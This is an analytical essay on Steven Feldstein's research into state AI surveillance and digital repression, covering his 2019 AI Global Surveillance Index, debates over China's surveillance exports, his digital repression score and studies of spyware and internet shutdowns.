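# Steven Feldstein on AI surveillance, digital repression and AI in war

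## Feldstein's background and his first account of AI and repression, to 2019

Steven Feldstein is a former US State Department official who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. He studies how governments use digital technology to control people and, more recently, to fight wars. In 2019 he published an index of the countries that use AI surveillance, meaning state monitoring of people with systems that analyse data automatically, such as facial recognition. His book *The Rise of Digital Repression* came out in 2021. Most of the ideas in both come from a few articles he wrote in 2019.

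Feldstein came to the subject through law and government. After a politics degree at Princeton and a law degree at Berkeley, he held a few junior posts. According to the dates in his curriculum vitae, he was then counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 2007 to 2011, under Joseph Biden and John Kerry. He ran the policy office of USAID, the US foreign-aid agency, until 2014. From 2014 to 2017 he was a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's human rights bureau under Barack Obama. That post took him to Kenya, Bangladesh and Zimbabwe, countries he later covered in his research. He held a chair at Boise State University from 2017 to 2020, and wrote the 2019 articles there while he was also a nonresident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. He then joined Carnegie full time. By November 2026 he directed its Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program, according to his Carnegie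 staff biography, *Steve Feldstein*.

### Digital repression and regime type

In a September working paper, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) defines digital repression as the use of information and communications technology to surveil, intimidate, coerce or harass opponents, in order to penalise them and deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. Whether a use of technology counts as repression under this definition depends mainly on its aim. A street camera is a tool of repression when police use it to list who came to a rally, but not when it helps them find a stolen car.

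An appendix to the paper sorts the techniques into six groups:

| Technique | What Feldstein puts in it |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | AI surveillance; monitoring of communications (phone tapping, social media monitoring, location tracking, spyware); laws that compel firms to keep or disclose data |
| Censorship | Blocking and removal of content or apps; slowing access to material or burying it under other material; laws on blasphemy, sedition, "false news", insulting the monarch and the like; financial pressure on groups |
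| Disinformation | False content from state or pro-state outlets; trolls, bots and fake accounts; manipulation of elections |
| Cyber attacks and hacking | Attacks that knock a target offline; intrusions that steal information |
| Internet shutdowns | Total blackouts; partial ones, such as slowed connections or blocked sites; national firewalls |
| Targeted arrests and violence | Arrest, long detention, assault or killing of people over political or social content |

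AI surveillance is one item in one row, though AI can also be used for censorship, disinformation and hacking. The rows also overlap. Spyware counts as surveillance, but an intrusion that steals information counts as hacking, and a national firewall is listed with shutdowns although its everyday use is censorship. The last row covers traditional police work, which is included because the victim's offence took place online.

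Feldstein also compares countries by regime type, which ranges from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. He takes his four categories from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores countries' political institutions, largely from expert surveys. In a closed autocracy, voters have no real say over who governs. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections but rigs or restricts them. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections and protects the freedoms of speech and association they depend on. A liberal democracy also protects individual liberties and has courts and a legislature that can check the executive.

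Feldstein used V-Dem's labels for regime types but assigned them by a different method. He averaged each country's V-Dem score with its scores from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, then divided the resulting scale into four bands. Some of the placements are odd. Singapore and Morocco, a kingdom whose monarch keeps much of the executive power, are both classed as electoral democracies, alongside Brazil and India. His comparisons between regime types are therefore imprecise in the middle of the scale.

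### What AI offers an autocrat

Feldstein (2019) published his theory eight months before the working paper, in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the January issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. In it, he asked why autocrats in particular would want AI.

Such rulers stay in power through coercion and co-optation (using rewards to bring potential rivals into the ruling coalition). Coercion requires police and soldiers, and in the full article, published in translation in Journal of Democracy em Português (2019), Feldstein sees two problems with relying on them. They are expensive, and their cost grows over time. They also threaten the ruler, because the resources that let a security service crush the opposition also let it act against the regime, a point Feldstein takes from the political scientist Milan Svolik. The ruler therefore faces a principal-agent problem, in which the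 security forces he relies on may disobey him or turn on him.

In his April paper *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein (2019) sums up AI's advantages for repressive regimes: it helps with the loyalty problem, costs much less than traditional surveillance, and works especially well against challenges from outside the regime.

The loyalty argument is the boldest of these. Secret police officers listen and watch, decide who is dangerous, and then arrest or intimidate them. This takes a lot of people (East Germany's Stasi, Feldstein notes, kept informants equal to 1 percent of the population), and those people hold secrets and powers that they could use for themselves. Software can take over much of the listening and watching and a good part of deciding who is dangerous. In Feldstein's account, the most advanced surveillance operations need few human agents, so the ruler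 relies less on people who might one day plot against him.

Somebody still has to make the arrest, though, and the ruler still has to trust him. Automation also requires engineers to run the databases, a company to sell and update the software, and analysts to check its alerts, none of whom the old secret police needed. Feldstein says little about their loyalty. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials will suppress alerts when the central government wants to hear about stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance, while vendors will overstate how reliable their products are. Their best example is from Henan province in China, where depositors wanted to protest after a banking scandal in 2022. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by switching their Covid health codes to red.

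Officials like these are not about to overthrow the ruler, but they still use his system for their own ends and feed him bad information. So AI seems to change which people a ruler has to trust, and how they might betray him, more than it frees him from having to trust anyone. He may still be better off, since a dishonest data clerk is less dangerous than a disloyal general. But by September Feldstein was writing that AI surveillance "overrides" loyalty problems, and his argument does not support so strong a claim.

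Feldstein's main example on cost is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities have held a million or more people, mostly Muslim Uyghurs, in re-education camps. A police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, pools data from cameras, Wi-Fi scanners, checkpoints, and bank and health records, and uses algorithms to search for suspicious patterns. Police can detain the people it flags indefinitely. Reported spending on security-related investment projects in the region rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017 alone. Feldstein says this is very little compared with what the same reach would cost without AI, but he doesn't estimate that cost. He also describes police posts a few dozen metres apart in some districts and tens of thousands of officers to staff them, so AI in Xinjiang was used in addition to a large police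 force, not in place of one.

False alarms also make AI surveillance more expensive. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If it is equally accurate for threats and innocent people, it will catch all or nearly all of the ten and also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Officers must then either check the whole list, which cancels the savings, or act on it unchecked. Better software shortens the list, but innocent people will still tend to outnumber real threats on it as long as threats are this rare. How much this hurts a ruler depends on whether he minds locking up innocent people. Feldstein thought the Xinjiang system probably produced many false positives, but the detentions continued.

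The third advantage rests on data about how autocrats lose power, and here the article is at its strongest. From 1946 to 1988 coups accounted for 48.6 percent of authoritarian exits. From 1989 to 2017 they accounted for 13 percent, and popular revolts and lost elections had become the most common causes. (The figures up to 2010 come from a dataset by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which Feldstein extended with Frantz's help.) A dictator who reads these numbers should spend his money on watching crowds and managing elections. Feldstein sketches three situations in which AI would help him:

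- A one-party regime fears mass protest. It uses spyware and social media analysis to map the opposition's networks, arrests a few organisers early, and watches for gathering crowds through cameras and phone data.
- A government wants to hold down a restive province, as in Xinjiang.
- An autocrat faces an election that he would like to win. Bots spread his message, personalised disinformation confuses voters, and faked videos discredit his opponents.

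The same numbers weaken the loyalty argument somewhat. If coups now bring down so few autocrats, protection against one's own security forces is worth less than it was in 1970. Loyalty still matters during mass protests, because a revolt usually succeeds only once soldiers refuse to shoot. In the older literature, Greitens (2016), in *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, describes a "coercive dilemma" in which a ruler must choose whether to design his security forces to manage popular mobilisation or to guard against a coup. If Feldstein is right, AI eases that dilemma, because a ruler could watch the public closely without first building a large force that might overthrow him. Xinjiang is a poor test of this because it also has many police posts.

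### The chilling effect

Surveillance can also change the behavior of people who aren't being watched. Feldstein argues that if citizens believe software reads every message and reports the critical ones, they have a strong reason to conform, and the state can silence them without violence. This is called the chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because they may be watched. Human agents produce it too, but they have limited time and attention. With an automated system, Feldstein says, citizens never know whether a bot is reading their texts or tracking their movements around town.

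The mechanism depends on what people believe, so a ruler can benefit from a system that works badly if people think it works well. Feldstein argues this from incentives and does not measure the size of the effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that the effect exists but call it a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when the guard is looking. They think the bluff is fragile because citizens who feign loyalty hide their anger from the ruler, and because fear can turn into open defiance once people have seen the system fail. In Iran, street cameras that detect women without a headscarf did not stop women from going out without one.

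The chilling effect complicates Feldstein's theory because the stronger it is, the less usable data a ruler has for the algorithms meant to spot the next protest. Frightened people post less, speak in code and leave their phones at home.

### When surveillance is lawful

Democracies use these tools too. Feldstein worried in January about American police software that learns from biased arrest records, and he cited the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry into domestic spying on civil rights activists. He thought established democracies had the checks to contain such abuse, and that the danger was much greater in fragile or backsliding democracies such as Hungary, Poland and the Philippines.

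The September paper separates legitimate surveillance from abuse using three tests from international human rights law, mostly as UN human rights officials have interpreted it.

1. Domestic law must allow the surveillance. The law has to be public, and precise enough for people to know how to stay within it. A vague law that leaves everything to an official's discretion fails.
2. The surveillance must be necessary and proportionate, which limits it to what a legitimate aim strictly and demonstrably requires.
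3. The interest behind it must be legitimate. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, held that the interest of the whole nation must be at stake, and that surveillance for the sole benefit of a government or a ruling group does not qualify.

The UN human rights office adds a demand for independent oversight, with courts that authorise surveillance and provide remedies for abuse.

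The tests apply to particular acts of surveillance, and Feldstein regards the technology itself as "value neutral". The tests are hard to apply from a distance, because an outsider can often find out that a city has bought facial recognition but seldom what the police do with it. His index therefore does not try to separate lawful from unlawful use. Democracies do not pass the tests automatically. For example, private contractors have put up towers along the US border with Mexico, some of which can spot a person 7.5 miles away. Feldstein writes that it is unclear how far American law covers these towers, let alone whether they are necessary and proportionate.

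### The January 2019 claim about China

In the *Journal of Democracy* article, Feldstein also wrote that "China is driving the proliferation of AI technology to authoritarian and illiberal regimes," and he called this a key component of Chinese geopolitical strategy. He thought Beijing gained from it because other governments threaten China's position less the more closely they resemble its own, and because a government that needs Chinese technology to control its population will come under pressure to follow China's line.

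His evidence was a set of deals. The Chinese company CloudWalk had reportedly agreed to supply Zimbabwe's security services with facial recognition and to build a national image database. Yitu, also Chinese, was equipping a Malaysian auxiliary police force with face-recognising body cameras. He also cited Chinese "safe city" projects in Pakistan, which built monitoring technology into cities, and sales of AI and facial recognition software to Argentina.

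The deals show that Chinese firms were selling and that some of the buyers were repressive. They are much weaker evidence of a strategy, and Argentina, a democracy, does not fit the pattern. The passage Feldstein quotes from China's AI plan is about reviving the economy and becoming an industrial and cyber superpower, and it does not mention exporting a form of government.

By April, Feldstein was undecided about whether China's motives for exporting AI were mainly strategic or commercial. The abstract of his paper that month repeats that the spread of AI to authoritarian regimes is an important part of Chinese geopolitical strategy. Four days after the date on that paper, Feldstein (2019) reported in *How artificial intelligence systems could threaten democracy*, an article for the news site The Conversation, that China had exported AI surveillance to at least 54 of the 90 countries he had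 studied. But he distinguished selling equipment for profit from sharing it for a geopolitical purpose. He wrote that dependence on China might come later, but that for now China's main motive appeared to be to dominate the market and make a lot of money.

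## The AI Global Surveillance Index and China's role, 2019–2022

In September 2019 Feldstein published his country data as the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index. It lists the countries where he found documented government use of AI surveillance, with the kinds of system each had and the main companies involved. The Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press covered it, and a group of economists later built a trade dataset from its sources.

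### How Feldstein built the index

One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched open sources on 176 countries, in English and other languages. Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability:

1. Major newspapers and magazines, such as the New York Times and the Economist.
2. Major national media outlets.
3. Web articles, blog posts and other thinly sourced material, which he used only after finding corroboration in several places.

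Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019, and a few go back to 2012.

Feldstein counted three kinds of surveillance system in the index. A safe city is a city-wide network of cameras, sensors and command centres that a vendor sells for public security. Facial recognition matches faces on camera against a database of images. Smart policing feeds arrest records, locations, social media posts and other data into software that directs police, identifies suspects or predicts crimes. He left out cloud computing, automated passport gates and networks of connected devices, which he classed as "enabling technologies".

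The index gives each country a yes or a no for each kind of system. Feldstein did not score how much surveillance a country carries out, because he thought so little was known that scoring it would introduce a lot of researcher bias. He also did not judge whether the surveillance was lawful. As a result, Denmark has as many ticks as China. He left out eight countries, including Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, because he had only circumstantial or anecdotal evidence for them.

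### The 2019 results

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries he studied, or 43 percent. The share was 51 percent among liberal democracies, 41 percent among both electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37 percent among closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, including China itself, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. The largest non-Chinese supplier was Japan's NEC, with 14. American firms were present in 32 countries, led by IBM with 11.

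Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries adopt the technology. His percentages are based on small counts, though, with 20 liberal democracies and 10 closed autocracies using it. Finding it in four more closed autocracies would have eliminated the gap, and those are the countries where a search of open sources is most likely to miss something. Newspapers are less likely to report a police contract in Turkmenistan than one in Denmark, for example. Vendors add to the problem. Feldstein was struck by how many of the safe-city case studies on Huawei's website were about towns in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The index is good evidence that many liberal democracies use these tools, since one reliable report is enough to confirm use in a country, but it is poor evidence that they use them more often than autocracies do.

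Feldstein thought military spending was a better predictor, because 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance. Of the other 126 countries, 35 had it, or 28 percent. But the ranking uses total spending, which puts big and rich countries at the top, and such countries buy more technology of every kind. Feldstein mentioned this himself. He also thought governments that take security seriously would want the latest tools. That may be true, but a ranking by total spending cannot separate this effect from the effects of size and wealth.

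Feldstein's figure for the growth of Chinese AI surveillance is less reliable. Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog, reported in 2018 that 18 of the 65 countries it assessed were using AI surveillance from Chinese companies. Feldstein wrote that a year later the number had risen to 47. The two counts come from different researchers, so some of the rise may only mean that Feldstein's team searched harder. Many of the systems were also older than the Freedom House report. Huawei's cameras in Nairobi, for instance, were already running when Pope Francis visited in 2015. The figure of 47 also seems to be wrong. The index table shows AI surveillance in 47 of the countries Freedom House assessed, but it lists no Chinese company for five of them (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea), so the comparable figure is 42.

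The paper contains a similar slip about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure finance and construction abroad. According to the summary, 36 members have Chinese surveillance technology, but according to a later passage, 36 of 86 members have AI surveillance technology from any supplier. If the later passage were right, 42 percent of members would have AI surveillance, compared with 43 percent of all countries, and membership would make no visible difference.

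The table supports the summary. Israel and South Korea each have five of the six possible ticks and no Chinese supplier, so both must be listed as Belt and Road members. The number of members with any AI surveillance therefore cannot equal the number with Chinese systems. Subtracting the paper's totals for the other five columns from the table's 308 ticks leaves 40 or 41 members with some form of AI surveillance (the paper gives smart policing as 52 countries in one place and 53 in another). That is 47 or 48 percent of members, compared with 38 or 39 percent of other countries. Chinese systems were in 42 percent of members and 29 percent of other countries, excluding China. Belt and Road members therefore bought more, but not dramatically more, and many of them are in Asia and the Middle East, where adoption was high anyway.

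### IPVM's objections

IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, checked the index's sources and found several errors. Its first complaint, in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, was that Feldstein had counted ordinary cameras as AI. He had cited 2009 case studies on China and South Korea by the camera maker Axis, which described simple internet-connected cameras without AI. He had also listed Infinova as a key company in the United States because of a Los Angeles transit project that used conventional video. Feldstein thanked IPVM, accepted that he had included some sources improperly and said he had updated the index.

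IPVM also questioned the evidence on Canada. One source described sensors for water leaks and flooding in Markham, and another was about facial recognition in shopping malls. Feldstein replied that he had kept the Markham source as an example of smart-city technology but had not counted it. He relabelled such items to make this clear and removed the source about malls.

The "key companies" column had bigger problems. For China, Feldstein listed Axis, which has a negligible presence there, and left out Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that does 95 percent of its business in the country. SenseTime, then the world's most highly valued AI startup, appeared only under Mongolia. Feldstein answered that he didn't want to drop companies altogether but wanted to be accurate about who supplied what. In the 2022 version he calls them "frequently mentioned companies", which more fairly describes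 what a search of open sources can find.

The disagreement over Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, was about what the index should measure. IPVM pointed out that Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and sold it in virtually every country, so both the total of 75 countries and Huawei's large lead were misleading. In IPVM's view, Huawei and IBM ranked high largely because their projects were better documented by the companies themselves. Feldstein replied that he was interested in government use at scale, such as 1,000 cameras linked to a command centre in a capital rather than a few bought by a police department. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the index doesn't measure scale, and the paper gives no minimum size for inclusion. His reply also doesn't answer the objection to the ranking of suppliers. Huawei's count of 50 countries is better read as the number where someone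 had documented a Huawei project than as a market share.

### The 2022 update

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the total to 97 countries out of 179.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart or safe city | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
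| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

The rise from 75 to 97 countries does not measure growth, because the update added a fourth category, software that monitors social media automatically, and a country could enter the index on that alone. (Feldstein later described the 2019 index as covering all four categories, but the 2019 paper has three.) The counts for the three original categories are safer to compare, and all three rose. Even so, the update draws on sources from 2012 to 2022, so some new entries may be old systems that nobody had found before.

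In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, a 2022 essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, Feldstein counted 52 democracies among the 97 countries. In the 2019 table, 45 of 75 were democracies. The fall from 60 to 54 percent is not a trend either, because he had switched from his own averaged scores to V-Dem's classification. He put the number of countries using Chinese surveillance technology at over 80.

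### Who drives the spread

Feldstein's September paper has evidence both for and against his January claim that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian governments.

Much of the criticism of China's role concerns financing. Chinese companies often offered soft loans with their products, on easier terms than a commercial bank would give. Feldstein named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not otherwise have got the technology. In Mauritius, long-term Chinese state finance came on condition that the government hire Chinese firms, and the government then turned to Huawei for its safe city. More recently, a study of 11 African countries by the research institute IDS found the same condition attached to large safe-city loans, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command. Nigeria had spent the most, over $470 million.

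The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials spy on opponents by intercepting their encrypted messages and tracking them through phone data. Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's video surveillance there, and Uganda later agreed to buy a similar system for $126 million. This is serious evidence against Huawei but weaker evidence about Beijing, because a company might do the same just to keep a good customer.

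Other governments buy from whichever suppliers suit them. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was building safe cities, the British arms company BAE had sold mass surveillance systems, NEC was selling facial recognition cameras and Google was setting up cloud servers. In his interviews in Thailand, Feldstein found no sign of a concerted Chinese sales campaign. "China hasn't offered any AI," an interior ministry official told him; the Thais had to ask for it. A Thai technology expert said the Phuket smart city that a minister had boasted about had turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. The index nonetheless lists Huawei, Megvii and ZTE among Thailand's suppliers.

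Feldstein presented this argument to a congressional commission in May 2020. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Feldstein (2020) said that thirteen African countries had advanced surveillance systems and that Chinese firms supplied all of them except Namibia. Nine of the thirteen had safe cities, all built by Chinese firms. But he said safe cities were "most likely" not a major tool of digital repression in Africa. Most African governments had neither the money nor the institutions to control people this way, he said, and they relied on internet shutdowns, arrests and spyware aimed at individuals, which was why he described repression there as "a human capital-intensive enterprise".

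This differs considerably from his theory of the year before, that AI spares a ruler the expense of a large security force. Feldstein now thought that digital tools strengthened states that already had disciplined forces and trained analysts, such as Egypt, and were much less useful to states without them. If so, rulers without such forces are the least able to replace their police with software, though they would gain the most from doing so.

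His account of Ethiopia is similar. ZTE had built most of the national telecom network, which gave China real influence over the government's choices, but researchers had traced the government's spyware to Israeli, Italian and German firms. Tekleberhan Woldearegay, a former head of the agency behind most of the country's digital repression, told Feldstein that the idea of secret dealings with China was "completely false" and that his agency had looked for the best technology everywhere. He had an obvious interest in saying so, although the spyware research supports him on the mix of suppliers. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, Feldstein said Chinese companies were "directly propping up" an oppressive government. They had stepped in because the country was under US sanctions and Western companies saw legal and reputational risks in selling to it.

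Local demand explains many of the purchases. An Atlantic Council paper on Kenya, South Africa and Uganda argues that accounts that focus on Chinese ambitions overlook African governments' own reasons for seeking these systems. Feldstein made a similar point in 2022 about India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya, which face terrorism, insurgency or large refugee flows. He also doubted that the systems worked very well. The authorities in Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater". An ineffective system could still frighten people into silence, but none of this measures repression. Feldstein quoted Sheena Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms abroad was "thin to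 nonexistent".

### Do Chinese exports increase repression?

Two statistical studies have since filled part of that gap. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from Feldstein's source library. They could confirm 313 of its 1,300 items as AI trade deals. The rest are not necessarily mistakes, since Feldstein also kept background material there, like the Markham article. The team then searched company websites and news reports for more deals, and found a total of 1,636 between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

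Feldstein wrote that China sold surveillance technology to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian states. By number of deals he was nearly right, because China's deals divide almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. But mature democracies are richer and buy more of most things, so Beraja and colleagues compared China's exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics. On that comparison, China's surveillance AI exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points. American exports show no such lean. Chinese aid does not explain the pattern, and neither do the bans that some American companies put on such sales from 2018.

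They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports of American surveillance AI. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant. If it holds, it fits Feldstein's argument that autocrats want AI to counter mass protest, and it suggests that buyers' fears drive at least some of the trade. It does not rule out a Chinese strategy, since the data cannot show whether Beijing subsidises these sales.

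Elections in the importing countries also got worse. Beraja and colleagues think this happened because governments seeking more control buy cameras and weaken elections at the same time, not because of the imports themselves. They found a similar, though noisier, decline where autocracies and weak democracies had bought American systems during unrest.

In their 2025 article *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter tested the effect on repression more directly, using records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries with no Huawei projects to estimate how repression in each recipient would have developed without Huawei, then compared the estimates with V-Dem's expert scores of actual repression. In autocracies, Huawei projects increased internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring by 20 to 25 percent of the average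 gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, and those with active civil societies, working courts and free media seemed best protected.

The scores may be a weak point because an expert who has read about Huawei's work in Uganda might mark a country down for having Huawei equipment. Carter and Carter found that Chinese aid and weapons did not have the same apparent effect. This makes it unlikely that the experts were prejudiced against China in general, but they could still have been prejudiced against Huawei. Carter and Carter got similar results with Freedom House's ratings, which also depend on expert judgement.

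The two studies disagree about which countries buy Chinese technology, probably because they studied different goods. Carter and Carter found that Huawei projects went to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid, regardless of regime type, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that regime type mattered and aid did not. About 90 percent of the Huawei money was for communications, much of it ordinary telecom equipment, and the records come from a database of Chinese development finance, so a link with aid is unsurprising.

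The Huawei results differ between autocracies and democracies, which supports Feldstein's 2019 argument that the quality of a country's governance matters most in deciding whether its government will abuse surveillance technology. But he had also tended to play down China's part by pointing to all the other suppliers. Their presence does not make Huawei's contribution harmless, and in autocracies it appears to have made repression worse. His answer about African safe cities may still be right. The effects Carter and Carter found were largest for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media, all of which are possible through a telecom network without street cameras. Because Huawei keeps its contracts secret, Carter and Carter could not separate the safe cities from the rest.

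## The Rise of Digital Repression and the research that followed, 2021–2026

If Huawei's projects increased repression in autocracies but not in democracies, their effect depends largely on the government that buys the equipment. In *The Rise of Digital Repression*, Feldstein (2021) asks why some governments use digital repression more than others, and why their methods differ. He began thinking about this in 2017, when he had just left the State Department and started hearing about Xinjiang. In an extract in Princeton Alumni Weekly, he recalls wondering whether China was exporting its methods, and how they related to internet shutdowns and online disinformation elsewhere.

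Feldstein argues that politics matters more than technology. He told E-International Relations that in his field research, existing repression or authoritarianism was the most important factor in whether a regime adopted digital methods. As a rule, he said, "bad governments will seek to do bad things" with whatever they can get hold of. Leadership, state capacity and the country's level of technology then help determine which methods it uses. The book classifies the methods much as his 2019 paper did, but drops cyber attacks as a separate category.

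Rulers also face what Feldstein calls the "dictator's digital dilemma". They want an open internet for the economic growth it brings, but they don't want their opponents to use it. A troll campaign doesn't harm the economy the way a blackout does by stopping banks and shops from working.

### The digital repression score

To compare countries, Feldstein used data from the Digital Society Project, which surveys experts on each country about politics online and works with V-Dem. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) sets out the questions. From the answers Feldstein calculates a digital repression score for each country and year. The version he published in January 2026, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, combines eight items:

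- how much the government filters the internet
- how often it shuts the internet down
- how often it shuts down social media
- how much it censors social media
- how closely it monitors social media
- how likely people are to face arrest for political posts
- how often the government spreads false information at home
- how often political parties do so

He combines them using factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates one hidden quantity from several measurements that tend to rise and fall together. A second score measures capacity, such as whether the government is able to filter the internet or shut it down. This lets him separate governments that can't repress digitally from those that choose not to.

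The book's data cover 2010 to 2019. Feldstein compares the score with regime type, with capacity, and with three older kinds of repression: violations of political liberties, physical violence by the state, and limits on private civil liberties. The main result is that more authoritarian countries repress more. *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression* (Feldstein 2023) calls the relationship "strong", with high scores for China, Iran and North Korea and low ones for the democracies of northern Europe.

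This result is compatible with his 2019 finding that regime type was a poor predictor of AI surveillance. The AIGS Index records whether a government has certain equipment, while the score measures how far experts think it controls, deceives and punishes people online, so Denmark can have the equipment and still score low.

The correlation with regime type is hard to interpret, though. It is partly true by definition, because V-Dem counts free speech as part of democracy, and a government that censors websites and jails people for their posts is restricting free speech. Both measures also depend heavily on expert judgement, so they carry the same risk of prejudice as the Huawei study. The correlation does not show which came first either, since a ruler can turn a weak democracy into an autocracy by silencing his critics online. Feldstein's claim that existing repression drives digital repression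 therefore needs support from his case studies.

A single score also hides differences in method, because a government that relies on lies can get the same score as one that relies on blackouts. The score therefore cannot explain why governments choose different means, which is half of Feldstein's question. To address this, the book also analyses the components separately.

Feldstein has also changed how he calculates the index. For the *2019 Digital Repression Index* (2020), he adjusted three items for the share of people who use social media, presumably because propaganda on Facebook matters less where few people see it. For the *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (2022), he adjusted five. Scores from different releases are therefore not directly comparable.

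### Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia

Thailand's government extended the country's tradition of censorship to the internet. Ogden and Hagen (2023) recount in *Digital Repression* that in 2020 the authorities arrested and harassed internet users and pro-democracy leaders who had criticised the monarchy. But Thailand also wants foreign investment, and Feldstein says its government will refrain from some measures if businesses think they would deter investors. In 2015, for instance, the ruling junta backed away from a plan to route the country's internet traffic through a single gateway after businesses and users objected. Feldstein found that neither the United States nor China had much influence on such choices.

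In the Philippines, the main method was disinformation. Rodrigo Duterte, the president from 2016 to 2022, was an elected populist with an enthusiastic following on Facebook. In 2016 Senator Leila de Lima led an inquiry into the killings in his war on drugs. Pro-Duterte accounts spread fabricated material about her, including a fake sex tape, and police arrested her in 2017 on drug charges that the courts later threw out. Feldstein similarly argues that Jair Bolsonaro and other Brazilian politicians turned to disinformation because their country's tradition of free expression would make website blocking unpopular.

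Ethiopia's government often used shutdowns, which were easy to impose because a state monopoly ran the telecom network. In June 2020, after the murder of the singer Hachalu Hundessa set off protests, the authorities cut off the internet for about three weeks. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had come to power in 2018 as a reformer, and Feldstein credits him with important changes. Shutdowns had not kept his predecessor in power. Opposition groups spread information about government abuses through physical networks, and their pressure helped force the change of leadership.

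The three cases are good evidence that local politics shapes the choice of method. They are weaker evidence on why some countries repress more than others, because all three governments repressed a good deal. A useful fourth case would have been a country with similar technology and a similar government that mostly did not interfere with the internet.

### Reception

Carnegie's page for the book quotes two favourable academic reviews. Anita Gohdes called it "the most detailed stocktaking" of digital repression to date, and Reyhan Topal thought its indexes a noteworthy contribution to method. Espen Geelmuyden Rød, in a short review for the *Journal of Peace Research*, liked the book's classification of techniques and its advice on resisting them. But because the case studies cover volatile countries, he wondered what digital repression does in stable autocracies and mature democracies.

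Rød also saw no clear reason to give AI and big data their own chapter, since governments already use them in everyday repression. AI surveillance is also separate in the data, where it has its own index and does not count toward the digital repression score. In December 2022, UofL News announced that Feldstein had won the University of Louisville's 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order for the book.

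### Spyware and shutdowns

The score also leaves out commercial spyware, software that private firms sell to governments for secretly extracting data from phones and computers. In a 2023 Carnegie paper, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Brian Kot found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private firms between 2011 and 2023. The 74 are not all spyware buyers, because the count includes buyers of forensics tools, which extract data from devices the police already hold. Forty-four of the governments were autocracies and 30 were democracies. V-Dem counts roughly 90 of each worldwide, so about half of all autocracies and a third of democracies were customers.

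Firms based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. Chinese companies matter much less here than in the AIGS Index, and Feldstein wrote the same year that European, Israeli and American firms sold far more spyware than Chinese ones.

The commercial spyware industry has survived repeated scandals. Feldstein and Kot attribute this largely to strong demand from governments, and to smaller firms that move in when a big one gets into trouble. A scandal in Greece illustrates the demand. In 2022 journalists reported that the spyware Predator had infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and that the national intelligence service had monitored him in 2020. The service had also wiretapped Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party. Its director and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. But the governments that could shut down the trade are also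 among its customers. According to reports that Ogden and Hagen cite, every EU member state had acquired commercial spyware, and the Israeli firm NSO alone had sold to 14 of them.

Internet shutdowns are cruder, and a government can order one without a foreign vendor. In a 2022 Carnegie paper, *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing*, Feldstein described how governments use them to quell protests, get through elections, secure coups and isolate conflict zones. Many were moving from national blackouts to restrictions on particular regions or services, which makes shutdowns harder to compare. The KeepItOn campaign counted 155 shutdowns in 29 countries in 2020, including 109 in India. Because a block on one district counts the same as a national blackout, India's total doesn't mean that Indians spent the most time offline.

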